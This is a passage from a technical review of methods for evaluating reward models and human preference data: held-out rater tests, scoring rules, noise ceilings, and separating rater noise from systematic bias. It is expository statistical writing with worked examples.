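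The researchers next fitted a second model to find out which properties of a pair predicted these probabilities. One important property was the gap between the rater's scores for the two responses, which indicates the strength of the preference. For PRISM pairs in the training data, the reward model did steadily better as this gap grew. On held-out pairs, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. This is disappointing because strong preferences should be easier for a model of raters to predict. The reward models apparently learned which training pairs had strong preferences without learning much about what makes a preference strong.

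Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models waste their capacity on memorising easy pairs. In PRISM, some of this effect could come from the training procedure, since the loss included the rater's score gap, sorted into four levels. Community Alignment is better evidence because the loss used for it had no such term. The researchers estimated the strength of preference from the choices of different people who saw the same prompt, and it again mattered about twice as much for training pairs as for held-out ones. However, a held-out rater's prompts could still appear in training if other people also answered them, so some held-out pairs may have been familiar to the model.

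The strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models did not receive this information but could infer it from style. Their scores ranked the 21 models much as human scores did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. On held-out pairs, predictions were much worse when the rater preferred the response from the less popular model. Training on such exceptions reduced the errors, which suggests that the reward models memorized them.

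The paper treats model identity as an artifact of how the data set was built. That goes a little too far, because people may like a language model's responses for good reasons, and its style may correlate with those reasons. But a reward model that mainly recognises popular language models will be of little use on a new one. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend benchmarks that hold out particular response models or groups of users. It would also help to compare the reward model with a simple baseline that predicts choices from the 21 models' average popularity and ignores what the responses say.

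Predictions for held-out raters in Community Alignment were markedly worse for people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, meant to include more people with less education. The researchers found no notable difference in these people's English or choice of topics, and think the reward models had memorised something specific to the wave. Education and wave overlap too much to separate their effects. A random split of raters puts people from both waves into training, so it makes sense to report accuracy for each wave and to hold out a whole wave at least once.

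The researchers deliberately trained these reward models to memorise more than usual. They made three passes through the data, although validation accuracy was best after one, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and then fell to 63% and 69%. Each pair's score is also noisy because the pair was held out of only five runs. A smaller repeat with a larger network gave similar results.

### Predicting new people

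An ordinary reward model makes the same prediction for everyone. To predict how a new person's choices will differ, it needs some of that person's choices. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested how much a few judgments help, using ten public data sets with about 20,000 people who judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. None of them judged AI responses, so the study is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence of how much chatbot users differ.

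Higashi divided the raters into ten groups and predicted each group's judgments with a model trained on the other nine. For each new person, the model estimated from a small set of their judgments how much weight they give to features such as how abstract a painting is, then predicted the rest of their judgments. With 20 attractiveness ratings per person, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of the remaining faces was 0.622, compared with 0.590 for the average rating by other people. When the faces were also new to the model, the gain was slightly smaller, at 0.025.

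Artworks showed much larger personal differences. Learning from 100 of a person's ratings raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55. About 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the main dimension of taste, which ran from abstract to figurative art, so the average rating is a misleading guide to which kind of art they like. But when 129 people, mainly students in Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks, personal information raised the correlation by only 0.028. Having fewer raters or ratings did not explain the smaller gain. Success with held-out raters therefore applies to the pool they came from, and the model needs to be tested again on a new population.

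A comparison with the average person is fair only if the average leaves out the person being predicted. Higashi computed the average from the training raters alone, and reports that including the person would have made it look about 0.03 more accurate. That is as large as the whole gain for attractiveness ratings. But the inflation must vary between data sets, because one person has less influence on the average of a larger group. All 2,501 people in the attractiveness study rated every face, so the effect there must be tiny. In a study where people arranged faces on a screen by similarity, only about 70 people judged any given pair, so 0.03 is plausible. The problem is much worse with three to ten raters per pair, which is common in preference data sets.

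### Scoring probabilities as well as choices

Suppose a model gives probability $q$ that a rater will choose response A. Let $y$ be 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 if not. Three common measures are:

- accuracy, the share of choices in which the rater picks the response with the higher predicted probability
- log loss, the average of $-y\log q - (1-y)\log(1-q)$
- the Brier score, the average of $(q-y)^2$

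Lower is better for log loss and the Brier score. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is zero only when the prediction equals the vote share, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. Log loss, which is used to train Bradley-Terry models, is also strictly proper. Accuracy is not, because it depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls. When 60% of raters prefer A, predictions of 60% and 99% are equally accurate, but their expected Brier scores are 0.240 and 0.392. The 99% prediction does worse than always predicting 50%, which scores 0.25.

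Log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the rater chooses B, a prediction of 99% for A gives a log loss of 4.6 and a prediction of 99.9% gives 6.9, while the Brier penalty can't exceed 1. A few careless clicks can therefore account for most of a very confident model's log loss, so it is useful to report both scores.

*Judging with Confidence* shows that a model's predicted probabilities can improve while its accuracy stays the same. The paper applies temperature scaling to a language model's predicted preferences, dividing every margin by the same positive number, which comes from separate calibration data. This never changes which response leads, so agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. The Brier score improved from 0.142 to 0.122, and the mean squared error against vote shares fell from 0.116 to 0.084.

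Good calibration is also not enough. If the order of responses is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because raters choose the first response half the time, but it cannot tell pairs apart. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model distinguishes lopsided pairs from close ones. In the same study, a version trained by reinforcement learning had a slightly worse calibration error than the temperature-scaled one (0.088 against 0.083) but a much better Brier score (0.095 against 0.122).

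### Attempts to match vote shares

Several recent projects train models to predict how people's judgments will divide. *Judging with Confidence* compared two ways of doing this, each using 50,000 labels. One used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the model directly on the vote shares. The other used 50,000 prompts with one vote each and rewarded the model according to the Brier score of its prediction. The second method worked better, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097. Training on single votes for many prompts can therefore work better than training on more precisely measured vote shares for fewer prompts.

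A squared error of 0.076 is still large. Predictions typically missed the vote share by about 28 percentage points (the square root of 0.076). Some of that comes from measuring each share with only ten votes, but this adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, which leaves a typical error of at least 23 points. The votes also came from Gemini, prompted to play different personas, rather than from people. The fine-tuned model agreed with human labels from another data set 73% of the time, but this accuracy doesn't show whether it predicts human vote shares.

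*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement among people with a small group of reward models. Each model counts as a weighted vote for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes for a response is meant to match the share of people who prefer it. The researchers add models one at a time, training each to correct the errors that remain. They tested groups of up to eight on four data sets and found that two to four models already predicted vote shares better than the best possible single model that always votes with the majority.

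A model that always predicts 100% for the majority's choice is easy to beat. If a share $p$ of people is in the majority, its squared error is $(1-p)^2$, while that of a model that always predicts 50% is $(p-0.5)^2$. The first error minus the second is $0.75 - p$, so always predicting 50% gives a lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%.

| Data set | Source of votes | Average votes per pair | Average majority | Better baseline |
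|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% | Always 50% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | Always 50% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | Always with the majority |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.56 | 84% | Always with the majority |

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, predictions made without looking at the prompts or responses would also have beaten the single-model baseline, if the test prompts resemble the rest of the data. A single Bradley-Terry model would be a stronger baseline, since it can predict a 60% vote share on its own. The experiment doesn't show that several reward models predict vote shares better than one with well-calibrated probabilities.

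Ratings on a scale contain more information than votes because they can show whether people who disagree fall into separate groups. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that produces many possible scores for a response by gradually turning random noise into ratings. They compared these scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4. On helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human distribution, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response.

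For correctness, the results were mixed. The new model was better by that measure (0.85 against 1.02) but worse than the same baseline on two other measures of distance between distributions. It also predicted several separate clusters of ratings for 38% of responses on which people differed by at most one point, compared with 62% of responses that some people rated low and others rated high. The model's predictions evidently contain some information about where people disagree. However, each response had only a few ratings, so the human distributions are rough estimates, and the model was compared only with simple baselines, not with other reward models trained to predict distributions.

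The predicted disagreement can still be useful when its exact level is wrong. On a benchmark of helpfulness comparisons, Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of pairs on which the model was least certain, and accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

### How predictable the raters are

To interpret an accuracy of 72%, we need to know how accurate a perfect model of the raters would be. Suppose raters split 90–10 on half the pairs and 60–40 on the other half. To predict a single new vote, a perfect model would always choose the more popular response, so it would be right 90% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Its overall accuracy, called the noise ceiling, would be 75%.

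Two randomly chosen raters agree less often than this. On the lopsided pairs, both choose the popular response 81% of the time and both choose the other 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. On the close pairs, they agree 52% of the time (36% + 16%). The average is 67%. A model with 72% accuracy would predict a person's vote better than another person's vote does, but it would still be three points below the maximum possible accuracy of 75%.

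A model can predict raters' choices more often than raters agree with each other without being superhuman, because raters report their own preferences and are often in the minority, whereas the model can pick the popular response every time. If a share $p$ of raters, at least 50%, prefers one response, the model's highest possible accuracy is $p$, and two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The model's ceiling is higher by $(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive unless the raters are evenly split or unanimous. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites 2022 simulations by Richie and colleagues that also show that a model's performance can exceed the agreement between annotators.

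If the average agreement rate is $a$, the ceiling lies between $a$ and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. For agreement of 67%, the range is 67% to 79%. The ceiling is 67% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and 79% if every pair splits about 79–21. A researcher who knows only the agreement rate can't narrow the range further.

A model can predict a person's judgments better than that person's own other judgments do. In Higashi's face-arrangement data, some of a person's arrangements predicted their other arrangements with a rank correlation of 0.309, while the model, which had learned from those arrangements and from many people, reached 0.338. One person's judgments are a noisy record of their taste, and other people's judgments help to filter out the noise.

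The ceiling also depends on what information the model is given. Take the earlier pool, in which half the raters choose A with 90% probability and half with 30%. A model with no information about the rater can be right at most 60% of the time. A model given the rater's half can predict A for the first half and B for the second, and be right 80% of the time. A personalised model can therefore exceed the ceiling for anonymous raters.

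Log loss and the Brier score also have limits, which are their lowest possible values. In the example with 90–10 and 60–40 pairs, a model that predicts every vote share exactly has a log loss of 0.499 and a Brier score of 0.165. The lowest possible Brier score is easy to estimate because $p(1-p)$ is half the probability that two random raters disagree. Raters in this example disagree 33% of the time, which gives 0.165. Two votes per pair are enough to estimate this without bias, provided there are many pairs.

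### Why majority labels raise the ceiling

Many data sets combine several votes into one majority label, which is easier to predict than a single vote because some of the individual variation cancels out. The ceilings below are for the same mix of 90–10 and 60–40 pairs.

| What the model predicts | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of one random rater |
|---|---|---|
| One new vote | 75% | 67% |
| Majority of 3 new votes | 81% | 70% |
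| Majority of 5 new votes | 84% | 71% |
| Majority of 25 new votes | 92% | 73% |

A model could not sustain 80% accuracy in the long run when predicting single votes, but it could exceed 80% on five-vote majorities. Researchers therefore should not compare a model's accuracy on majority labels with the agreement rate between individual raters. As the number of votes grows, the highest achievable accuracy approaches 100% unless some pairs are exactly tied. This happens because majority labels leave out the minority's votes, not because raters become more predictable.

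When the target is a vote share, measurement error sets the limit instead. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with $n$ votes per pair, even a model that predicts every true share $p$ perfectly has an average squared error equal to the average of $p(1-p)/n$. In our example, this is 0.033 with five votes and 0.0066 with 25.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

Real vote shares are unknown, so the ceiling has to be estimated from a few votes per pair. The obvious estimate, the average share of votes that went to the majority on each pair, is too high because majorities look larger than they are when there are few votes. When a pair truly splits 60–40, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the average majority among three votes is 76% instead of 60%. Across the whole example, the estimated ceiling would be 84% with three votes and 80% with five, though the true ceiling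 is 75%.

Log loss has a similar problem. Calculating the lowest possible log loss from the observed shares of five votes gives an average of about 0.39 instead of 0.50, so a model that predicts the true vote shares exactly would seem to have a lot of room for improvement.

Split-panel estimation avoids scoring a majority on the same votes that produced it. The researcher randomly divides each pair's raters into two groups, then scores the first group's majority choice and the model's choice as predictions of the second group's votes. Averaging the results over many random splits makes them less dependent on any one split.

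This estimate of the ceiling is usually too low, because a small first group sometimes picks the less popular response. In our example, it averages 71% with five raters in that group. Scoring the same five votes against themselves gives 80%, so the true value of 75% lies between the two estimates. With 25 raters, the range narrows to 73% to 76%.

Inoshita used a split of this kind for emotion labels on short texts. When a text had an odd number of annotators, the extra one went to the group used to estimate the ceiling. The data had only 3.4 annotators per text on average. The estimated unavoidable error on seven emotion categories ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. As a share of one classifier's actual errors, it ranged from 38% to 103%, and a share above 100% is impossible for a true ceiling. Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the errors were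 unavoidable. A similarly cautious bound is sensible for preference data with three or four votes per pair, where a single precise ceiling would be misleading.

Inoshita also warns that a ceiling applies only to particular annotators, instructions, context and response options. Carelessness and confusion in the votes lower the ceiling, so better instructions could raise it. The ceiling doesn't show how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is genuine difference.

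### Checking a leave-one-out formula

Another way to judge a model is to compare it with a human. A leave-one-out estimate takes each rater in turn and checks whether that person agrees with the majority of the others. Zhu and colleagues report such a figure for TASTE, where five designers judged each pair. They describe it as the accuracy of a single rater against the majority of the other four, and calculate it as

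$$\frac{\max(v_A, v_B)}{5}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the numbers of votes for each design. The average is 74.1%. Their best model agreed with the majority on 61.1% of pairs, so they conclude that it is about 13 points below the level of a single designer.

The formula measures how often designers agree with a majority that includes their own vote, which overstates agreement in 3–2 splits. For each of the three designers in the majority, the other four are tied at 2–2. For each of the two in the minority, the other four are 3–1 against. If a tie counts as half right, the average agreement is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 30%, while the formula gives 60%.

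| Votes | Share of pairs | Published formula | Actual leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | | 74.1% | 60.2% |

Dropping the ties instead of counting them as half right gives 64%. Either way, a single designer is much less accurate than the paper suggests.

For a fair comparison, the model must predict the same four-vote majorities as the designers. Zhu and colleagues report that it is right on 65.3% of 5–0 pairs, 60.0% of 4–1 pairs and 60.2% of 3–2 pairs. If we leave out each designer in turn and count ties as half right, its accuracy comes to about 58%. The gap between the model and a designer is then about two points, not 13.

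One way to test any such formula is to apply it to raters who flip coins. The result should be 50%, because nobody can predict a coin flip more than half the time. Five coin-flippers split 5–0 on 6.25% of pairs, 4–1 on 31.25% and 3–2 on 62.5%, and the published formula gives 68.75%. (The paper lists the average majority for random raters as 62.5%, which is the share of 3–2 splits.) More than two thirds of the distance between 50% and the published 74.1% could therefore appear even if the raters shared no preferences.

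The paper's other ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model predicts every 5–0 and 4–1 majority correctly and guesses at random on 3–2 splits. This method would also give a ceiling of 68.75% if every voter flipped a coin. It wrongly assumes that the model can predict lopsided votes that arise by chance, and it ignores that a real 60–40 preference makes a 3–2 split somewhat predictable. Neither of the paper's ceilings is a reliable upper limit.

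### What to report

A useful report states the target, what the researcher held out, and how many people judged each pair. It also compares the model with a simple baseline and with the best possible predictor. Suppose the test uses 1,000 new prompts, each with one pair of responses judged by ten new raters. Half the pairs split 90–10 and half split 60–40, and the reward model always gives the more popular response an 80% chance of being chosen.

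| Measure, for single votes | Always 50% | Reward model, with 95% interval | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% ± 1.2 points | 75% |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.499 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.190 ± 0.007 | 0.165 |

The model has reached the accuracy ceiling, but the other two rows show that its probabilities are still wrong. It is underconfident on the lopsided pairs and overconfident on the close ones. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these errors, and temperature scaling couldn't fix them because every margin has the same size.

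The intervals assume that errors on different pairs are independent, but usually each rater judges many pairs, so one unusual rater can affect many results. In that case, the researcher should calculate the intervals by repeatedly resampling both raters and prompts. To compare two reward models, the researcher should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores on the same votes.

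With real data, the last column is also an estimate. The Brier limit can be estimated from the disagreement rate, with its own interval, while the accuracy ceiling is better reported as a range based on the split-panel and same-vote estimates. Repeating the table for each held-out group of raters and each held-out response source would show whether the reward model does poorly on raters or language models absent from its training data, despite a good average.

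## Separating rater noise from systematic bias

A model that reaches the noise ceiling predicts raters' choices as well as anything could, but those choices may differ from the judgment the developer wants to model. The differences include rater noise, which averages out over repetitions, and systematic bias, which shifts choices in a consistent direction however many the developer collects.

### Random flips and a length bias

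Suppose 80% of raters would choose response A over response B if nobody made mistakes. In one project, raters click the wrong button at random on 10% of pairs, so A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the votes. In another project, nobody misclicks, but raters mistake length for thoroughness, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response. Without this bias, the log-odds of choosing A are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. They rise to 1.89 if A is longer, giving it 87% of the votes, and fall to 0.89 if A is shorter, giving it 71%.

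Over many such pairs, with A longer half the time, the length-biased raters choose A 79% of the time. That is closer to the true 80% than the 74% from random flips, so a researcher who checks only the average would think the biased raters were better.

Flips at any rate below 50% pull a vote share towards an even split but never past it, whereas a length bias can reverse the majority. Suppose A is the shorter response, and 55% of raters would prefer it if they made no mistakes. A 10% flip rate lowers A's share to 54%. A length bias that moves the margin from 0.20 to −0.30 lowers it to 43%.

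| Raters per pair | Chance that A wins the majority, with 10% flips | Chance that A wins the majority, with length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 43% |
| 25 | 66% | 23% |
| 101 | 79% | 7% |
| 1,001 | 99% | under 0.1% |

Adding raters corrects the random errors but makes the biased majority more certain to be wrong.

### The parts of a rating

Ratings on a scale make the different errors easier to define. Suppose rater $j$ scores response $i$ on occasion $t$. We can write the score as

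$$y_{ijt} = \mu + v_i + b_i + s_j + d_{ij} + o_{jt} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the item value, $v_i$, is how far the response lies above or below average on the judgment the developer wants. Shared bias, $b_i$, is the error that all raters make about this response. Rater severity, $s_j$, is how generous or strict the rater is in general, so a strict rater has a negative value. The rater-by-item difference, $d_{ij}$, is this rater's lasting opinion of this response, beyond what the other terms explain. The occasion effect, $o_{jt}$, raises or lowers everything the rater scores in one session, and $e_{ijt}$ is momentary noise. A score of 6 out of 10 might consist of an average of 5, plus 1 for item value, 0.5 for shared bias, −1 for severity, 0.7 for the rater-by-item difference, −0.4 for the occasion and 0.2 for noise.

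| Part | Data that identify it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rater severity | Many raters who all score the same responses | The raters' average scores |
| Rater-by-item difference | The same raters scoring the same responses again | Departures from the averages that recur |
| Occasion effect | The same raters and responses in several sessions | Each rater's average from session to session |
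| Momentary noise | Repeats within a session | Scatter between a rater's repeated scores |
| Item value plus shared bias | Many raters per response | The responses' average scores |
| Shared bias alone | An outside standard or an experimental manipulation | Scores against the standard, or before and after the change |

If each rater scores each response only once, we can't separate the rater's lasting tastes from momentary noise, and a rater having a bad day looks like a harsh rater. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a similar limit. People who chose differently the second time may have changed their minds, or they may have been unsure all along. Repeating some of the choices within the first session would have helped to tell these apart.

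Psychologists use generalizability theory to estimate how much each part of a score varies. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to scores from language models. The method distinguishes errors that change the order of responses from those that move all scores up or down together. Suppose the variance is 1.0 between responses, 0.6 for rater-by-item differences and 0.9 for momentary noise. If ten raters score each response once, the error variance in the ranking is (0.6 + 0.9)/10 = 0.15. If one rater scores each response ten times, it is 0.6 + 0.9/10 = 0.69, because repetition averages out the noise but not that rater's own tastes.

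The share of variance that is not error, called the generalizability coefficient, is 1/(1 + 0.15) = 0.87 for the ten raters and 0.59 for the single rater. With 100 raters it reaches 0.99. But if 20% of the variance between responses is bias that the raters share, unrelated to the responses' real value, the average of those 100 raters correlates only 0.89 with the real value, and adding more raters will not raise the correlation above that. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls for a comparison with trained human raters and targeted checks for bias before anyone treats such scores as valid.

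The coefficient also depends on the design. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used essay scores from designs that crossed writers, tasks and raters. With two tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, and adding tasks raised it for both.

### Severity and what pairwise choices remove

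Correlation does not measure a rater's severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied language models that scored essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' average severity differed by up to 219 points, and these differences made up 16.7% of the total variance. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher who chose a model by correlation would not have noticed its severity.

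The study also tested whether severity depended on essay quality. This is easy to get wrong because the essays one person scored very highly include some that this person overrated, so any other judge will tend to look strict on them. The researchers therefore grouped essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models with a second human rater, whose errors were independent of the grouping.

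A rater's severity can also vary by question. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term for each combination of rater and survey question to a standard measurement model, and applies it to ratings of hate speech. In the largest disagreements, language models seemed to take severe questions more literally than people did, but to apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. A single severity figure for each rater would average these opposite tendencies.

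Pairwise choices remove the effect of a rater's overall severity, because a strict rater marks both responses down equally. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared scores and pairwise choices from experts on aesthetics. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely on how to rank the items when they made pairwise choices, but the rate at which they chose option A still ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, and their rate of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Pairwise choices also keep any bias that favors one response over the other, including a bias towards length.

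### Standards and manipulations

Comparing raters with each other can't separate a shared bias from real value, because both add the same amount to every rater's score for a response. Researchers can separate them by checking ratings against an outside standard, such as the correct dose for a medical question. To check similarity ratings, they can show raters two identical responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did. In one round, 15 of 16 judgments gave identical responses the top score of 5. These standards cover only questions with a known answer, and raters who are accurate about doses may still be biased about tone.

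An experiment can also separate bias from value. To test for length bias, an editor could write a short and a long version of each response with the same content. If the bias is 0.5, 62% of raters will choose the long version. In the 80% example, comparing each version with the same rival gives margins of 1.89 for the long version and 0.89 for the short one. Their average is the true margin of 1.39, and half their difference is the bias of 0.5. With random flips instead of bias, 74% of raters would choose each version over the rival.

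This experiment shows that length changes choices, but it doesn't show that this effect is a mistake. The longer version may be easier to follow, in which case the extra 0.5 is part of what people value. To call it a bias, the researcher has to assume that extra words without extra content are worthless.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result about this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior $\pi = p(R)$ and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

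Their first theorem is that for any behavior $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out absurd planners like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. They show that three useless explanations are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment. In the third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails to get it.

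A sensible explanation of a person's choices has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of the consistency parameter $\beta$ and of both values leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, raters pick A 80% of the time if they value A more by 1.39 and tend to choose what they value more ($\beta = 1$), or if they value B more by 1.39 and tend to choose what they value less ($\beta = -1$).

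Nobody believes the second account, but the length example has rival explanations that are all plausible.

| Value of A over B apart from length | Value of greater length | Length bias | Votes for A when longer | Votes for A when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 0.5 | 87% | 71% |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 0 | 87% | 71% |
| 1.39 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 87% | 71% |

The raters in these rows make the same choices, although some would want a chatbot to ignore length, some to write more, and some to write less. Held-out data cannot distinguish the three explanations because they also make the same predictions for it.

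Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of the first theorem trivial. The results on simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, such as how much detail it takes to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture, and by itself shows that simplicity cannot determine even the direction of a preference.

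Separating rater noise from systematic bias matters to a developer who wants to predict what raters would choose without their mistakes, but not to one who only wants to predict vote shares.

### Assumptions that make partial separation possible

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that they cannot get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. For preference data, useful assumptions include the following.

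| Assumption | What it allows a researcher to estimate | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raters usually choose what they value more | The direction of their preferences | Raters misread the instructions or share a strong bias |
| A feature such as screen position has no value | The bias from that feature, by randomizing it | The feature is useful after all |
| Some answers are known to be right | The error rate on those questions | Errors differ on other questions |
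| Raters judge better with more time and a way to check facts | Bias, as the change from their first choices | The extra information misleads them |

Researchers can combine assumptions to correct for both noise and bias. If raters have both the length bias and the 10% flips, A gets 79% of the votes when it is longer and 67% when it is shorter. These two numbers are not enough to determine the true margin, the length bias and the flip rate. But suppose raters also judge pairs with an unmistakable answer and get 10% wrong. If the flip rate is the same on all pairs, the researcher can undo the flips by subtracting 0.1 from each vote share and dividing by 0.8, which returns the original 87% and 71%. If length has no value, these shares give the true 80%.

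Asking people to correct their own choices is not fully conclusive, because what counts as "better conditions" depends partly on which arguments the researcher presents. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

### Choices between answers that are both acceptable

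Forcing raters to pick one option can also create a consistent error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one answer is reasonable. They divide the variation in ratings into real differences between raters, lapses of attention, and the effects of a forced choice. In their notation, the observed distribution of choices is

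$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ records which sets of options raters would endorse after careful thought, $E$ adds errors, and $F$ describes how raters pick one option from a set.

Suppose 30% of raters think only the longer response is acceptable, 30% think only the shorter one is, and 40% would accept either. If those who accept either always pick the longer one, it gets 70% of the votes. This apparent strong preference for length comes entirely from how people break ties. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without rater error, forced choices do not determine $\theta^*$ unless every reasonable set of answers has its own option. Adding a "both are acceptable" option would reveal the 30–30–40 split.

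The paper presents theory, simulations and a case study on existing data, but no new ratings. The simulations compared ways of choosing a language model to stand in for human raters. Forced-choice effects often distorted the comparison more than rater error did, even when 30% of ratings were wrong. Rater errors affect all candidate models in much the same way, but each model breaks ties differently.

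In the case study, five language models judged the toxicity of online comments. In the main result, the usual agreement measure selected a model that performed 34% worse than the best one, but this depends on an assumption. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one category, so the researchers had to assume what share of people in that category would also have accepted "toxic" as an answer. If 30% would have, the selected model made the same decisions as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best model. If 20% or fewer would have, the usual measure selected the best model.

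### What raters believe about the AI

Raters with the same goals may choose differently because their beliefs differ. For example, suppose a self-driving car can take a fast route along a cliff or a slow route inland. A rater who trusts the car may prefer the cliff route, and one who doesn't may prefer the inland route, though both want to arrive quickly and safely.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to watch a simulated car drive well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and some random removals to equalize the groups, 46 people remained in each.

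People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen good driving did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than most work on rater bias. But the researchers analyzed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have changed which answers those were. A crash video could also make people more cautious in general, even if it didn't change their beliefs about this car.

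The paper also includes a simulation in which a car-like agent sometimes moves at random near a cliff. Training usually worked best when the simulated raters knew how often this happened. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed perfect control produced better results than raters who knew the rate.

A similar effect in chatbot data seems likely but untested. Raters who think a chatbot often invents facts might prefer a hedged answer to a direct one even when both are correct. If all the raters share that belief, their preference for hedging will look like something they value.

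### Tired or distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also bias raters' choices in one direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data. The evidence it cites for strain comes mostly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, and it notes that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

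Their model is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a fraction $f$ of choices come from raters in a changed state, and that state moves the choice probability by $\delta$, the pooled probability changes by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53–47. This change remains in the average even if the raters are independent of each other.

Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it reduces how much information they provide. If raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% vote share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, so a 3-point change would be very hard to detect.

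Small changes can still matter after training. A move from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the margin. In the idealized form of RLHF that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, this multiplies the odds that the language model writes the favored response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple.

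One prediction is that the preference for validation grows as a rater sees more distressing material. Testing this requires rater identifiers and a record of what each rater saw. A trend over a shift could also come from changes in the prompts, so a developer could randomize the order of the sensitive prompts that raters have to judge anyway.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

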